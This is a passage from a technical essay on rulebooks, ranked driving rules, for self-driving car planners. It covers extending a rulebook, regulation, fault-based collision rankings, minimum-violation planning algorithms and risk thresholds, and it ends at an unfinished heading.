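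Trajectory a comes last in every version because the example puts blockage first. A car with this rulebook would never wait for a truck to move if it could get past, even if the truck were about to leave. The example is meant to be minimal, and it has no rule about oncoming traffic. A rulebook for a real street would need to rank collisions above blockage, and it would probably need to score blockage by the length of the wait.

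### Adding to a rulebook without overturning it

Censi and colleagues let a designer extend a rulebook in three ways. The designer can add a priority between two rules, as in the choice between b and c. The designer can also merge rules of equal priority into one, using any formula that rises whenever either original score rises, or add a new rule below all the existing ones.

Merging brings the weighted sum back on a small scale. In one of their experiments, a car has to turn left at a junction, but a stationary vehicle keeps it from moving into the left lane in good time. One rule scores how much too close to the junction the lane change happens, and another scores how far the car's heading departs from its normal path. The researchers gave the two equal rank and merged them:

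merged score = lateness of the lane change + constant × turning

Changing the constant changed the best trajectory. A designer who merges rules like this has the same trouble choosing a weight as one who puts every rule into one sum. But a bad choice does limited damage, because no constant can make smooth steering outweigh a rule that ranks above the merged rules.

These operations provably never reverse a strict preference. If trajectory x was better than y before the change, it is still better afterwards. Trajectories that were incomparable may become ranked, and adding a rule at the bottom may make one of two equally good trajectories better than the other.

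The guarantee fails if a designer adds a rule anywhere else. A new rule at the top can overturn everything beneath it. A rule added to the side can also reverse a ranking, but less obviously. Suppose a rulebook contains only lane keeping, so a trajectory that stays in its lane is better than a smoother one that doesn't. A manufacturer adds smoothness as a rule incomparable with lane keeping, which makes the two trajectories incomparable. It then declares the two rules equal and merges them with a large weight on smoothness. Now the trajectory that leaves the lane is better, although nobody ranked smoothness above lane keeping.

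Whoever writes a base rulebook has to think of every important rule at the start. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road cars drive on. If a country added that rule at the bottom, it would rank below passenger comfort. The international rulebook would need to already have a general rule, such as "keep to the side that local law requires", in the right place.

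The choice between "equal" and "incomparable" also matters more at this stage. A later designer can rank two incomparable rules in either order. If the rules are equal in the base rulebook, the permitted operations let the designer merge them but not rank one above the other.

### Fixing the top of the ranking by law

These operations let the law set base priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers, as Slutsky suggests. The regulator publishes a base rulebook. Each manufacturer adds priorities until its planner can always choose, and may also add a set of its own rules ranked below the existing ones. By the theorem, a manufacturer that uses only the permitted operations cannot reverse any of the regulator's preferences.

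If the four-rule rulebook were the base, for instance, one manufacturer could rank lane keeping above clearance and build cars that choose b, while another could rank clearance above lane keeping and build cars that choose c. An inspector would accept both, but would object to a car that chose d when c was available, since c is better than d under every permitted extension.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability after public debate. They consider all priorities below human safety open to discussion. Aptiv made a similar case to public officials, arguing that cars could differ in "driving style", as drivers do, while following an agreed set of ranked principles. The company would have benefited from rules in a format it already used, though this doesn't weaken its argument.

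*Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, which Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026, develops the approach further. According to Iowa State University, it includes algorithms for finding plans under complex priority structures, and the researchers look for every optimal action under the ranking, not just one. In the four-rule example, those actions would be b and c. After a crash, an investigator could use such a set to check whether the car's action was acceptable.

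The investigator could also ask why the car chose one trajectory over another. Wongpiromsarn proves that if an alternative does better than an optimal trajectory on one rule, the optimal trajectory must do better on another rule that is not lower in priority. If a passenger complains that the car chose c and left its lane, the manufacturer must be able to name a rule that b would have violated more, in this case clearance.

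A law that fixed only the top of the ranking might still change little in ordinary driving. Suppose it put avoiding harm to people first and left the rest to the manufacturer. When a car is behind a parked truck, nearly all the trajectories its planner seriously considers harm nobody, so they tie with zero violations of the top rule. The manufacturer's part of the ranking then determines whether the car waits, squeezes past or crosses the line.

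The regulator would also have to fix the violation scores, because the theorem assumes they don't change. Chang and colleagues tried scoring the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road using only the car's centre instead of its whole outline. On a public dataset of trajectories that people had compared in pairs, this changed 69 of the rulebook's preferences, even though the ranking of the rules stayed the same.

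### Classes of equal rules

Incomparable rules suit a regulator who wants to leave choices open, but they are awkward for a planner that has to act. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* avoids them with a priority structure called TORQ ("total order over equivalence classes"). TORQ groups rules of equal priority into classes and ranks every class above or below every other.

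The classes need a definite order because, when the control method can't satisfy every rule, it relaxes the lowest class, then the next lowest, until it finds a solution. If some rules couldn't be ranked against each other, there would be no definite next class to relax. The same order supports a pass-or-fail test, in which an examiner rejects a recorded trajectory if the method finds another that violates the ranked rules less.

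The drawback is that designers have to decide every case. In the obstacle example, designers using TORQ would have to either rank lane keeping and clearance or call them equal. If they called them equal and simply added the two scores, b and c would tie at 1, and b would then win on path length. But this result depends entirely on how the two scores are scaled, and c would win if crossing the boundary scored 0.9 instead of 1. Designers would therefore have to invent a common measure for the safety of property and the safety of animals, even if they thought none existed.

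Ranking many rules is hard because there are so many possible orders. Nineteen rules can be ranked one above another in about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways, and Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders at more than 10<sup>35</sup> if rules can also be equal or incomparable. They therefore sort their 19 rules into seven groups and rank the groups. For example, the safety-critical group includes rules against collisions, and the social interpretability group contains rules that make the car easier for others to predict. Seven groups can be ranked one above another in only 5,040 ways, which is a more manageable number for people to discuss.

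They also use the ranking to turn a list of breaches into one number. Each rule gets a weight of 2<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of rules below it, and the car's error is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A collision breaks the top rule and scores 8, while breaking all three other rules scores only 6. This weighted sum follows the ranking only because it ignores how badly the car broke each rule.

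A weighted sum is a rulebook whose designer has merged all the rules into one. A planner with hard and soft constraints is a rulebook with two levels, except that a rulebook still compares trajectories when none of them satisfies the upper level. Iowa State University reports that the 2026 paper makes the general claim that designers can write logical rules, optimisation goals and constraints in the same framework. This is useful for comparing planners on equal terms. But even a bad weighted sum is a rulebook, so knowing that a planner uses one isn't enough to predict much about how it will drive.

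### Collisions the car causes and collisions it suffers

The most contentious ranking that Censi and colleagues propose is based on blame. They split the rule against collisions in two, and put avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. If a car is travelling too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane, and would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerved, this ranking makes it stay in its lane.

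They tested the idea by giving a planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both coming towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop, which was too far even if the vehicles had been stationary. The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact. When collisions counted equally regardless of fault, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions had higher priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

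The ranking by fault therefore led to the harder impact. By a simple calculation that ignores reaction time, a car braking in its lane under these conditions would hit the other vehicle at about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h). If swerving gave it one more metre to brake, a figure invented for illustration, it would hit at 3.4 m/s, with about a third less kinetic energy.

At these speeds, many people might accept the harder impact. The oncoming driver has done nothing wrong, and swerving would shift onto her a danger that someone else created. Drivers also rely on other cars to stay in their lanes. The sensors may also have detected an obstacle that isn't there, in which case braking in the lane would merely be unnecessary, but swerving would cause a crash.

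But the ranking doesn't depend on speed. Suppose the car could either hit the wrong-way driver at 60 km/h or scrape the oncoming car at 10. The faster crash has 36 times the kinetic energy, but the rulebook would still have the car choose it, because it ranks any at-fault collision as worse than one where the car isn't at fault. This ranking also protects the manufacturer from liability better than it protects people. Suppose a child runs into the road and the law wouldn't blame the car for hitting her. If the car could avoid her only by swerving into an empty parked car, it would be at fault for that collision, so a rulebook with just these two collision rules would direct it to hit the child.

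Designers could put a rule about harm to people above both fault rules. If that rule compared exact kinetic energies, though, fault would hardly ever matter, because two crashes almost never have the same energy. As a compromise, they could score harm in coarse steps, such as none, minor, serious and fatal, and use fault to choose between crashes in the same step. The car would then probably stay in its lane in the nuTonomy experiment, scrape the oncoming car in the 60 km/h case, and hit the parked car to save the child. Crashes near the border between two steps would still be a problem, and so would estimating injuries in a fraction of a second.

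Censi and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that their fault example "fully captures the concept" of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017. RSS uses formulas to define what a careful driver does, such as how much distance to keep and how to brake when the distance gets too short. A car that follows them should never cause a collision, though others may still run into it. The fault ranking needs a way to tell which collisions the car has caused, and most of RSS is devoted to providing one. RSS and rulebooks are better seen as complementary, since RSS could supply the test for fault and a rulebook could define how much fault matters compared with harm, lane keeping or progress.

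Blame also seems to affect how people judge much milder situations. In one scenario from the dataset that Chang and colleagues used, several pedestrians come close to the car. Their default rulebook favoured evasive moves, such as a lane change, to keep as much clearance as possible. Most people who judged the trajectories wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the shortage of clearance themselves. They suggest distinguishing breaches that the car initiates from those that others initiate. In effect, this would extend the split between the two collision rules to clearance, where a mistake about blame does far less harm.

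### Rankings that change with the situation

Chang and colleagues doubt that one order suits every situation. By default, they rank progress below the rules about staying on the road and on the correct side of it. For an ambulance on duty, they would allow progress to rank above those rules, so that it could drive against the flow of traffic for a while. At busy junctions, where hesitation confuses other drivers, they would give priority to behaving predictably. If a car's brakes were weak, they would rank the rules about keeping a distance higher.

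Some of these cases, such as weak brakes, can change the score without requiring a new ranking. In the earlier stopping-distance example, halving the braking from 6 to 3 m/s² raises the distance from 105 m to 180 m. A clearance rule based on stopping distance would then require an extra 75 m, even with its rank unchanged.

Designers could split the ambulance's rule against driving on the wrong side of the road into two versions. One applies off duty and ranks above progress, and the other applies on duty and ranks below it. Whichever version doesn't apply gives every trajectory a score of zero, so it has no influence on the choice. A single fixed order then covers both situations. Unlike a legal exception, the on-duty version still penalizes driving on the wrong side, which favors trajectories that spend as little time there as possible.

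The same method works for any finite number of situations, as long as all the trajectories being compared share the same situation. One fixed order can therefore cover them all in principle, but it might become unmanageable. If each of three situations had its own version of every rule, 19 rules would become 57. Switching between a few short rankings may be easier to write and check.

Chang and colleagues tested whether using a separate ranking for each scenario brings a model closer to human judgement. With one ranking for all scenarios, their rulebook matched people's choices between trajectories about 81% of the time. They then kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the best order of the other groups in each scenario, which raised agreement to between 85% and 86%. This is some evidence that priorities depend on context. However, the test left out progress and comfort,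 which left four groups to reorder and 24 possible orders. Picking the best of 24 orders for each scenario cannot lower agreement on the comparisons used to pick it, so part of the gain could come from fitting quirks of the data.

Five years after the nuTonomy paper, one of its co-authors still regarded the right order as an open problem. In *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) assume that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane, but write that the exact structure of the hierarchy "remains unknown".

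Switching between rankings can also make a car weave, a risk that a fixed order avoids. Suppose a car ranks clearance above lane keeping in light traffic and the reverse in dense traffic. It starts to pass the truck on a wide path, but a few more vehicles arrive and the software reclassifies the traffic as dense. The car steers back towards its lane and closer to the truck. Then one vehicle turns off, and the car steers out again. Neither ranking contains a circular preference, but a car that replans several times a second could keep alternating between the two paths. Designers would have to hold the ranking fixed until the car finishes the manoeuvre, unless a collision threatens.

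## Computing the plan that breaks the least important rules least

With a ranking and a violation score for each rule, a planner can compare any two trajectories, but it can't compare them all because a car can steer and brake in infinitely many ways over the next few seconds. Minimum-violation planning means searching for the trajectory that violates the ranked rules least when the car can't satisfy every rule. Every method so far makes some compromise to keep the search manageable, and that compromise can determine whether the car passes the double-parked truck or stays behind it.

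### Searching a graph of possible moves

Later methods build on *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), which plans routes for robots that cannot carry out all their instructions. In one example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked car because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane. The method represents the robot's surroundings as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are possible moves between them. The designer writes each instruction in linear temporal logic and assigns it a reward. The algorithm returns the route with the largest total reward.

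To find this route, the algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the route node by node and tracks whether the route satisfies the formula. It then combines the graph and the automata into one larger graph, whose nodes record where the robot is and what state each automaton is in. The algorithm searches this larger graph once instead of running a separate search for every subset of instructions.

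A route gets either the full reward for a formula or none of it, so a mild breach loses as much reward as a serious one. The rewards also add up, so two minor rules can outweigh a major one unless the designer sets the rewards far enough apart, as Chang and colleagues do with their weights.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) fixed both problems in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*. To score a breach, they find the shortest time that must be cut from the trajectory for the rest to comply, then multiply it by the rule's weight. If a car spends 3 seconds in the right lane, 4 in the left and 5 in the right again, its score for "always keep right" is 4 times the weight. They add up the scores within each group of rules and compare trajectories lexicographically by these totals. If two trajectories tie, they choose the faster one.

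Their algorithm also builds its own graph. It picks a random state of the car, such as a position, heading and speed, and adds it to the graph along with any connections that the car could physically drive. It keeps adding states and updating the best trajectory found so far until time runs out. The researchers prove that the result converges to the best possible trajectory as the number of states grows. They ran the algorithm in simulation and on a self-driving system for on-demand city transport.

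The proof gives no bound on how bad the trajectory might be after a tenth of a second. The graph also grows quickly with the number of rules, because a node may need a copy for every combination of automaton states. Ten rules with two states each can require as many as 1,024 copies of a node.

The algorithm minimizes violations only among trajectories that reach the goal, which is a less obvious weakness. If the goal is beyond the truck and the truck never moves in the model, the car has to go round it. Reyes Castro and colleagues assume that the car can reach the goal, but not that it can do so safely. If collision avoidance were just one of the ranked rules and every route to the goal involved a crash, the algorithm would return the route with the mildest crash instead of keeping the car where it is.

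### Accepting a plan that is nearly the best

When some rules are incomparable, many trajectories can be optimal at once, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, published an algorithm in August 2026 that looks for a small set of substitutes instead. It needs a rulebook, a tolerance such as 1%, and a graph in which every edge has a violation score for each rule. It works like this:

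1. Take the most promising unfinished path, judging by its scores so far plus a lower estimate of what the rest will add.
2. Discard it if another path to the same node is at least as good under the rulebook, or if a finished path is already an acceptable substitute.
3. Otherwise, extend it along every edge. If two paths reach the same node with similar scores, keep only one of them, together with the lowest score that either path had on each rule.
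4. Repeat until no unfinished paths are left.

A path's score is the sum of its edges' scores, so engineers can only use measures of violation that add up along a path, such as time above the speed limit. This rules out measures such as the highest excess speed.

For every possible path, the algorithm's output contains an acceptable substitute, but "acceptable" is defined loosely. Suppose that the tolerance is 10% and that path y scores 1 on both of two ranked rules, while path x scores 1.05 on the higher rule and 1,000,000 on the lower one. Because x is within 10% of y on the higher rule, it counts as an acceptable substitute whatever its score on the lower one. The algorithm may therefore return x without y, although y is better on both rules. The researchers acknowledge that the returned paths need not be optimal or even close to it. They considered a stricter definition, under which a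 substitute could score worse on a lower rule only if it were clearly better on a higher one. But they show that an acceptable substitute for one path might then be unacceptable for another path that is no better than the first, so the search could no longer discard paths safely.

The looseness matters less when the car can obey the higher rule completely. Ten per cent of zero is zero, so if a path has a collision score of zero, its substitute must also score zero. A tie at zero also doesn't excuse violations of lower-ranked rules. The risk arises when every path violates the higher rule at least slightly, as with a rule about comfort or delay.

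Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues tested the algorithm on a laptop, using random graphs and a road map with 321,270 nodes. With the tolerance set to zero and one rule ranked above three others, it finished all but the three largest of 25 road-map problems within five minutes, while the older exact method by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli finished none. With a tolerance of 1%, on random graphs with four rules, the new algorithm ran up to 16 times as fast as an approximate version of the older method, although that version returns only optimal paths.

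These tests involved finding routes through a network, not manoeuvres around a truck. Even exact searches that explored at most 100,000 nodes could take several seconds, far too long for a car that replans ten times a second. For now, the algorithm seems better suited to choosing a route before departure or investigating a crash.

### Optimizing one rule at a time

A graph search can only return moves that are in the graph. Other planners adjust the car's accelerations and steering angles directly, which allows smoother trajectories. A standard way to follow a ranking in this setting is sequential optimisation:

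1. Find the lowest possible score on the top rule.
2. Freeze that score. Among the trajectories that do no worse on the top rule, find the lowest possible score on the second rule.
3. Freeze that score too, and continue down the ranking.

In the earlier example with an obstacle and four trajectories, suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping. The first step minimizes blockage and eliminates trajectory a, which stops behind the obstacle. The second minimizes clearance violations and eliminates b, which squeezes past. Trajectories c and d tie on lane keeping, and the planner chooses c because it is shorter. Five rules require five optimizations, and if each one finds the true minimum, the result is the lexicographic optimum.

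A solver often starts from one trajectory and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck. Suppose the starting trajectory stops behind the double-parked truck. Its collision score is already zero, so the first optimisation changes nothing. To improve progress, the solver would then have to move the trajectory forward and sideways. But a trajectory that goes a little further forward and only slightly to the side hits the corner of the truck, and the solver can't accept it because the collision score is frozen at zero. It therefore never reaches the trajectories that clear the truck, and the car waits even if progress ranks above lane keeping.

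### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Like TORQ, Xiao and colleagues' algorithm relaxes the least important rules first, and it tries combinations of rule classes in a fixed order. Suppose that comfort ranks lowest, lane keeping and the speed limit rank equally in the middle, and avoiding collisions ranks highest. The algorithm first relaxes nothing, then comfort, then the middle class, then comfort and the middle class together. It relaxes the rule against collisions only after that, first alone and then in combination with the others. It stops as soon as it finds a solution.

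With three classes, the algorithm runs up to eight rounds, and each additional class doubles that number. With the seven groups that Chang and colleagues use, it would run up to 128. In each round, the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for every time-step, and each problem usually takes less than 0.01 seconds. A full round for a trajectory with 100 time-steps therefore takes up to about a second, and 128 rounds take about two minutes. Running rounds in parallel would reduce this time, and most situations would need only a few rounds.

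To enforce a rule, the algorithm limits how fast the car can use up its safety margin. In the simplest version, a car that may approach an obstacle at 5 m/s when it has 10 m to spare may approach at only 0.5 m/s when it has 1 m to spare. This requires a smooth formula for distance, but the distance between two rectangular vehicles can run from any corner or edge of one to any corner or edge of the other, which makes 64 cases. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with a row of discs and measure the distances between the discs' centres. With three discs on each vehicle, there are nine distances to check.

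The discs overstate a vehicle's width. Covering a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide with three discs requires a radius of 1.17 m, so the discs stick out 27 cm on each side. A planner using them might reject a gap that the car would fit through. Five discs reduce the excess to 11 cm but increase the number of distances to check.

One of their simulations resembles the case of the double-parked truck. A parked vehicle is in the way, another vehicle is moving nearby, and there are two pedestrians, one of whom has just got out of the parked vehicle. The car can't obey every rule, so the algorithm relaxes the least important one, which sets a minimum speed. The car then stops behind the parked vehicle. By the researchers' definition, no trajectory is better. But they write that this "might not be a desirable behavior", so they also relax lane keeping and comfort, and the car goes round the parked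 vehicle.

The ranking determines which rules the algorithm can relax, but once it has relaxed several, it returns to a weighted sum to decide how much to violate each. It minimizes the sum of their squared violations, with larger weights for more important rules. A large improvement on a lower-ranked rule can therefore justify a small violation of a higher-ranked one, as long as the algorithm has relaxed both.

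### A single reward that preserves the ranking

Veer and colleagues avoid the many rounds by turning the ranking into one number. Each rule has a margin, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. For N rules, with rule 1 the most important, the reward is the sum of these terms:

reward for rule i = a<sup>N−i+1</sup> × (1 if satisfied, 0 if not) + margin ÷ N

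The constant a must be greater than 2, and the margins must lie between −a/2 and a/2. The researchers use a = 2.01. With three rules, satisfying the first is worth 8.12 points, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule therefore beats one that satisfies only the other two, by 8.12 to 6.05. The margins can't reverse this order, because the lead is 2.07 points and the average margins of two trajectories can differ by at most 2.01. The researchers prove that the scoring preserves the ranking for any number of rules.

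The reward depends first on whether the car satisfies each rule, and only then on how badly it breaks any of them. This can lead to a very bad choice when the car can't avoid breaking the top rule. Suppose the ranking is no collisions, then lane keeping, then a minimum speed. A car can stay in its lane and crash at 50 km/h, or cross the line and crash at 5 km/h. Both trajectories break the first rule and satisfy the third. Staying in the lane earns another 4.04 points, which no difference in margins can offset, so the planner chooses the crash at 50 km/h. A rulebook that scored collisions by impact speed would rank the crash at 5 km/h as better.

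The margins only break ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules, and the planner combines them in a plain average. A trajectory with a worse collision can therefore rank higher if it does well enough on a minor rule. In the tests by Veer and colleagues, the collision margin depends on the car's position, rather than on impact speed, and is measured relative to a 10 m by 4 m zone around each other vehicle.

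The researchers replace the reward's jump from 0 to 1 with a steep but smooth curve to suit their solver. The proof covers only the version with the jump. On the smooth curve, a trajectory that barely breaks a rule still earns part of the reward for obeying it.

The planner adapts well to different situations. With the same ranking and settings, it changed lanes to avoid a stationary car when there was a gap beside it, used the shoulder when there was no gap, and stopped when it was going slowly enough to do so. When a double-parked car left enough room, it drove past within its lane. But it had exact information about how everyone else would move. It would also wait behind a truck that blocked the whole lane, because both rules about lane lines rank above the minimum speed rule.

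### Why no single number can represent the full order

If the scores for how badly a car breaks each rule can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula can combine two or more of them into one number that always puts the more important rules first. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and his result applies to every function, not just weighted sums.

Suppose such a function existed, with lower numbers for better trajectories. For each possible score on the top rule, it would give different numbers to a trajectory that scores 0 on the second rule and one that scores 1, leaving a gap that contains a fraction. The gaps for different top scores can't overlap, because the trajectory with the lower top score always ranks better, whatever the second score. Each possible top score would therefore have its own fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions,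 so the function can't exist.

The reward used by Veer and colleagues avoids this because the rank depends only on which rules a plan satisfies and which it breaks, and N rules have only 2<sup>N</sup> such combinations. In principle, a designer could also round the scores and join their digits into one long number. But five scores of six digits each make a 30-digit number, and the usual number format in computers holds only about 16 digits. The number would also jump whenever a higher digit changed, so it would be of little use to a solver that relies on gradual improvement.

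### Weights that shrink at different rates

*Lexicographic Descent* minimizes a weighted sum whose weights change during the search. The top rule keeps a weight of 1, while the weights of the other rules shrink towards zero, faster for less important rules. The weighted sum therefore approaches the lexicographic order but never quite reaches it. Early in the search, the lower rules still have enough weight that they can move the solver out of places where sequential optimisation would get stuck.

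The result depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink. In a simple test problem with two rules, two separate valleys satisfy the top rule equally well, but one satisfies the second rule better. The researchers started the solver from 10,000 random points. When they divided the lower weight by 1.1 at every step, the solver reached the best point from only 2.5% of the starts, because the second rule lost its influence too early. With a slower schedule it succeeded from 73.5%, and with the slowest from all of them. The researchers prove only that the method reaches a point where no small change improves the top rule, a guarantee no stronger than that of sequential optimisation.

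The October 2026 version tests the method on traffic recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. In the simulation, the car replans every 0.1 seconds and looks 4 seconds ahead, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The researchers compared Lexicographic Descent with sequential optimisation in 150 ordinary scenarios. They also built and ran 15 variants of a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The table gives the average violation of each rule, from the most to the least important.

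| Rule | Ordinary: Lexicographic Descent | Ordinary: sequential | Cut-in: Lexicographic Descent | Cut-in: sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and clearance | 0.0006 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.00006 |
| Correct carriageway | 0.00003 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Arrival on time | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Lane keeping | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

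In 117 of the 150 ordinary scenarios, the two methods tied to within 0.001 on every rule. The sequential method's averages are high because of a few bad runs. In two of those runs, the car drove off the road and stopped there.

In the cut-in scenario, the car could stop behind the traffic or move into a free lane on the left. Arriving on time ranks above lane keeping, so changing lanes is better. The sequential method stayed behind the traffic in all 15 variants. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and did better under the ranking in 13. In one of its two failures, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder.

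Thirteen out of 15 is less decisive than it sounds, because the variants all come from one scene, in which the researchers shifted the car's starting position by up to 2 m and its speed by up to 1 m/s. They also made both methods start from scratch at every planning step, whereas in the ordinary scenarios each plan started from the previous one. The average violation of the most important rule in the cut-ins was nearly 70 times as high with Lexicographic Descent. Most of this probably comes from the failures, but a ranking that puts safety first is supposed to prevent that kind of trade.

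The weights may be part of the reason. The solver takes 480 steps per plan, and on the researchers' schedule the weights at the last step are about 1, 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05. The top rule then counts only about twice as much as the second, so a plan that raises the collision score by 0.01 still gets a better weighted total if it lowers the carriageway score by 0.03. For the top rule to count 100 times as much as the second, the solver would need about 10<sup>16</sup> steps. The car's plan therefore comes from an ordinary weighted sum whose weights are fairly close together, although the method would follow the ranking if the number of steps grew without limit.

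It is also unclear whether the method can run in real time. The researchers gave both methods the same number of solver steps and reported no computing times. A car on the road can't pause while the planner works, as a simulation can. To replan every 0.1 seconds, the solver would have to complete each of its 480 steps in about 0.2 milliseconds.

### Adding a ranking to a learned driver

Some driving systems learn to drive instead of searching for a plan with explicit rules. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of human drivers or let it practise in simulation, and the network learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory. It can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, such as edging out before passing. But it has no list of rules that an engineer could reorder, so the ranking has to be a separate component or part of the training.

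The simplest approach is to have the network propose, say, 50 trajectories and use a rulebook to choose among them. This resembles the first stage of the planner by Veer and colleagues, except that their trajectories come from a fixed tree of 7,776. The software can compare the proposals rule by rule, so it doesn't need to combine the rule scores into a single number or make them smooth. If several proposals tie, it can pick the one most typical of human drivers, according to the network.

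The car can then only do what the network proposes. If the drivers in the recordings always waited behind trucks, the 50 trajectories might not include one that goes round a truck. In an emergency, all 50 might end in a collision that hard braking would have prevented. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a few standard manoeuvres to the list, including an emergency stop.

Engineers can also build the ranking into the training. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts a network's behaviour in simulation to increase its average reward. The reward that Veer and colleagues designed preserves the ranking for single trajectories, but averaging over many drives can undo it. For example, ignoring the margins, the three rules are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. A network that always satisfies the first two rules and always breaks the third averages 12.16 points. A network that satisfies all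 three on 99% of drives but breaks only the top rule, by crashing, on the other 1% averages 14.09 points, so training would favour it. A much larger constant a would reverse the result in this example, but the problem would return at a low enough crash rate.

A ranking can also be used to check a finished plan. The pass-or-fail test mentioned earlier, which Xiao and colleagues also use, could do this because it works on trajectories from any source. The learned driver would keep control most of the time, and the car would switch to a better trajectory if the test rejected the learned driver's plan. This requires a second planner fast enough to find alternatives while the car is moving, and the check is only as good as the alternatives that planner finds.

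Without a tolerance, such a check would interfere too often. In one test, the researchers drew a trajectory by hand that passed a parked vehicle. Its violation scores were 0.025 for lane keeping and 0.01 for clearance from a moving vehicle, and it broke no other rules. The algorithm rejected it in favour of a trajectory that kept the full clearance but was so slow that it scored 0.742 on the minimum-speed rule, where 1 means standing still throughout. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference can make a trajectory fail their test, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would prompt a closer look. An engineer reviewing recorded drives could take that closer look, but a moving car has to choose a trajectory immediately.

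## Deciding how much risk justifies breaking a lower rule

Tolerances matter even more when outcomes are uncertain. Almost no trajectory has zero risk of a collision, because a pedestrian can always trip and fall into the road. If avoiding collisions ranks first and the planner compares risks exactly, it will break lower rules to any extent for even the smallest reduction in collision risk.

A car with such a planner would hardly move. Suppose the planner calculates collision risk as the probability of a collision times the square of the car's speed. Slowing from 50 km/h to 49 cuts the risk by 4% even if the probability stays the same. Slowing to 48 cuts it further, and so on down to zero. Progress ranks lower than collision risk, so the planner considers it only when choosing between options with equal risk, and a slower speed always has less risk until the car has stopped.

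Moral theories with strict priorities have the same problem. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what such a theory implies when an act might break the higher rule but probably won't. One answer is to forbid the act if there is any chance of a violation, but then a court could never convict anyone, since guilt is never certain. Another is to apply the higher rule only when a violation is certain, but then it almost never applies. The remaining answer is to forbid the act when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold. Engineers have mostly settled on this approach, though Huemer criticizes it too. In *Moral priorities under risk*, however, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations using tools from decision theory.

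### A threshold for each rule

In the risk-aware rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn published in March 2026, every rule has a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the rule's uncertain violation score into one number, and the planner then counts only the part above the threshold:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The planner ranks trajectories by excess risk in the same way as by violation scores. Suppose the threshold for collisions is one in a million, and three trajectories past the double-parked truck have collision probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 3 in a million. Their excess risks are 0, 0 and 2 in a million. The planner ranks the third below the other two and uses the lower rules to decide between those. Because the threshold is part of each trajectory's score, the planner still can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

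Researchers used thresholds on ranked goals before rulebooks existed. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied them to Q-learning, a training method in which software estimates the total future reward of each action. The method caps each estimate at a threshold, so all actions that are good enough for a higher goal tie, and the car uses the next goal to choose between them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that such variants of Q-learning perform very poorly in most cases. Q-learning assumes that an action's value depends only on the current situation. This is no longer true with thresholds, because how much more risk is acceptable can depend on how much the car has already taken.

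A designer could also use a relative tolerance, called slack, such as accepting a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. This works for travel time but is awkward for safety. If the safest trajectory has a 10% chance of a collision, a slack of 20% allows a 12% chance. If staying parked has no chance of a collision, the same slack allows no risk, so the car again stays put.

A fixed risk threshold seems to bring back the trade-offs that a ranking was meant to exclude. Whoever sets it at one in a million has decided that this much risk is acceptable for getting past a truck. But the trade-off is more limited than in a weighted sum, where a long enough delay can justify any risk. With a threshold, no delay justifies a higher risk if the car has a trajectory that stays within the limit.

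The limit causes odd behaviour. The car would let its collision risk rise from 0 to 0.99 in a million to save one second, but would not let it rise from 1 to 1.01 in a million to save an hour, even though that increase is only about a hundredth as large.

Below its threshold, the collision rule doesn't distinguish between trajectories. Wongpiromsarn proves that if any trajectory stays within every threshold, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that do. The car could therefore choose the more dangerous of two such trajectories for no benefit. A designer could prevent this by adding the collision rule again at the bottom of the ranking, with a threshold of zero. The added rule would break ties in favour of safety and, like any rule added at the bottom, couldn't reverse an existing strict preference.

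### Four ways to measure risk

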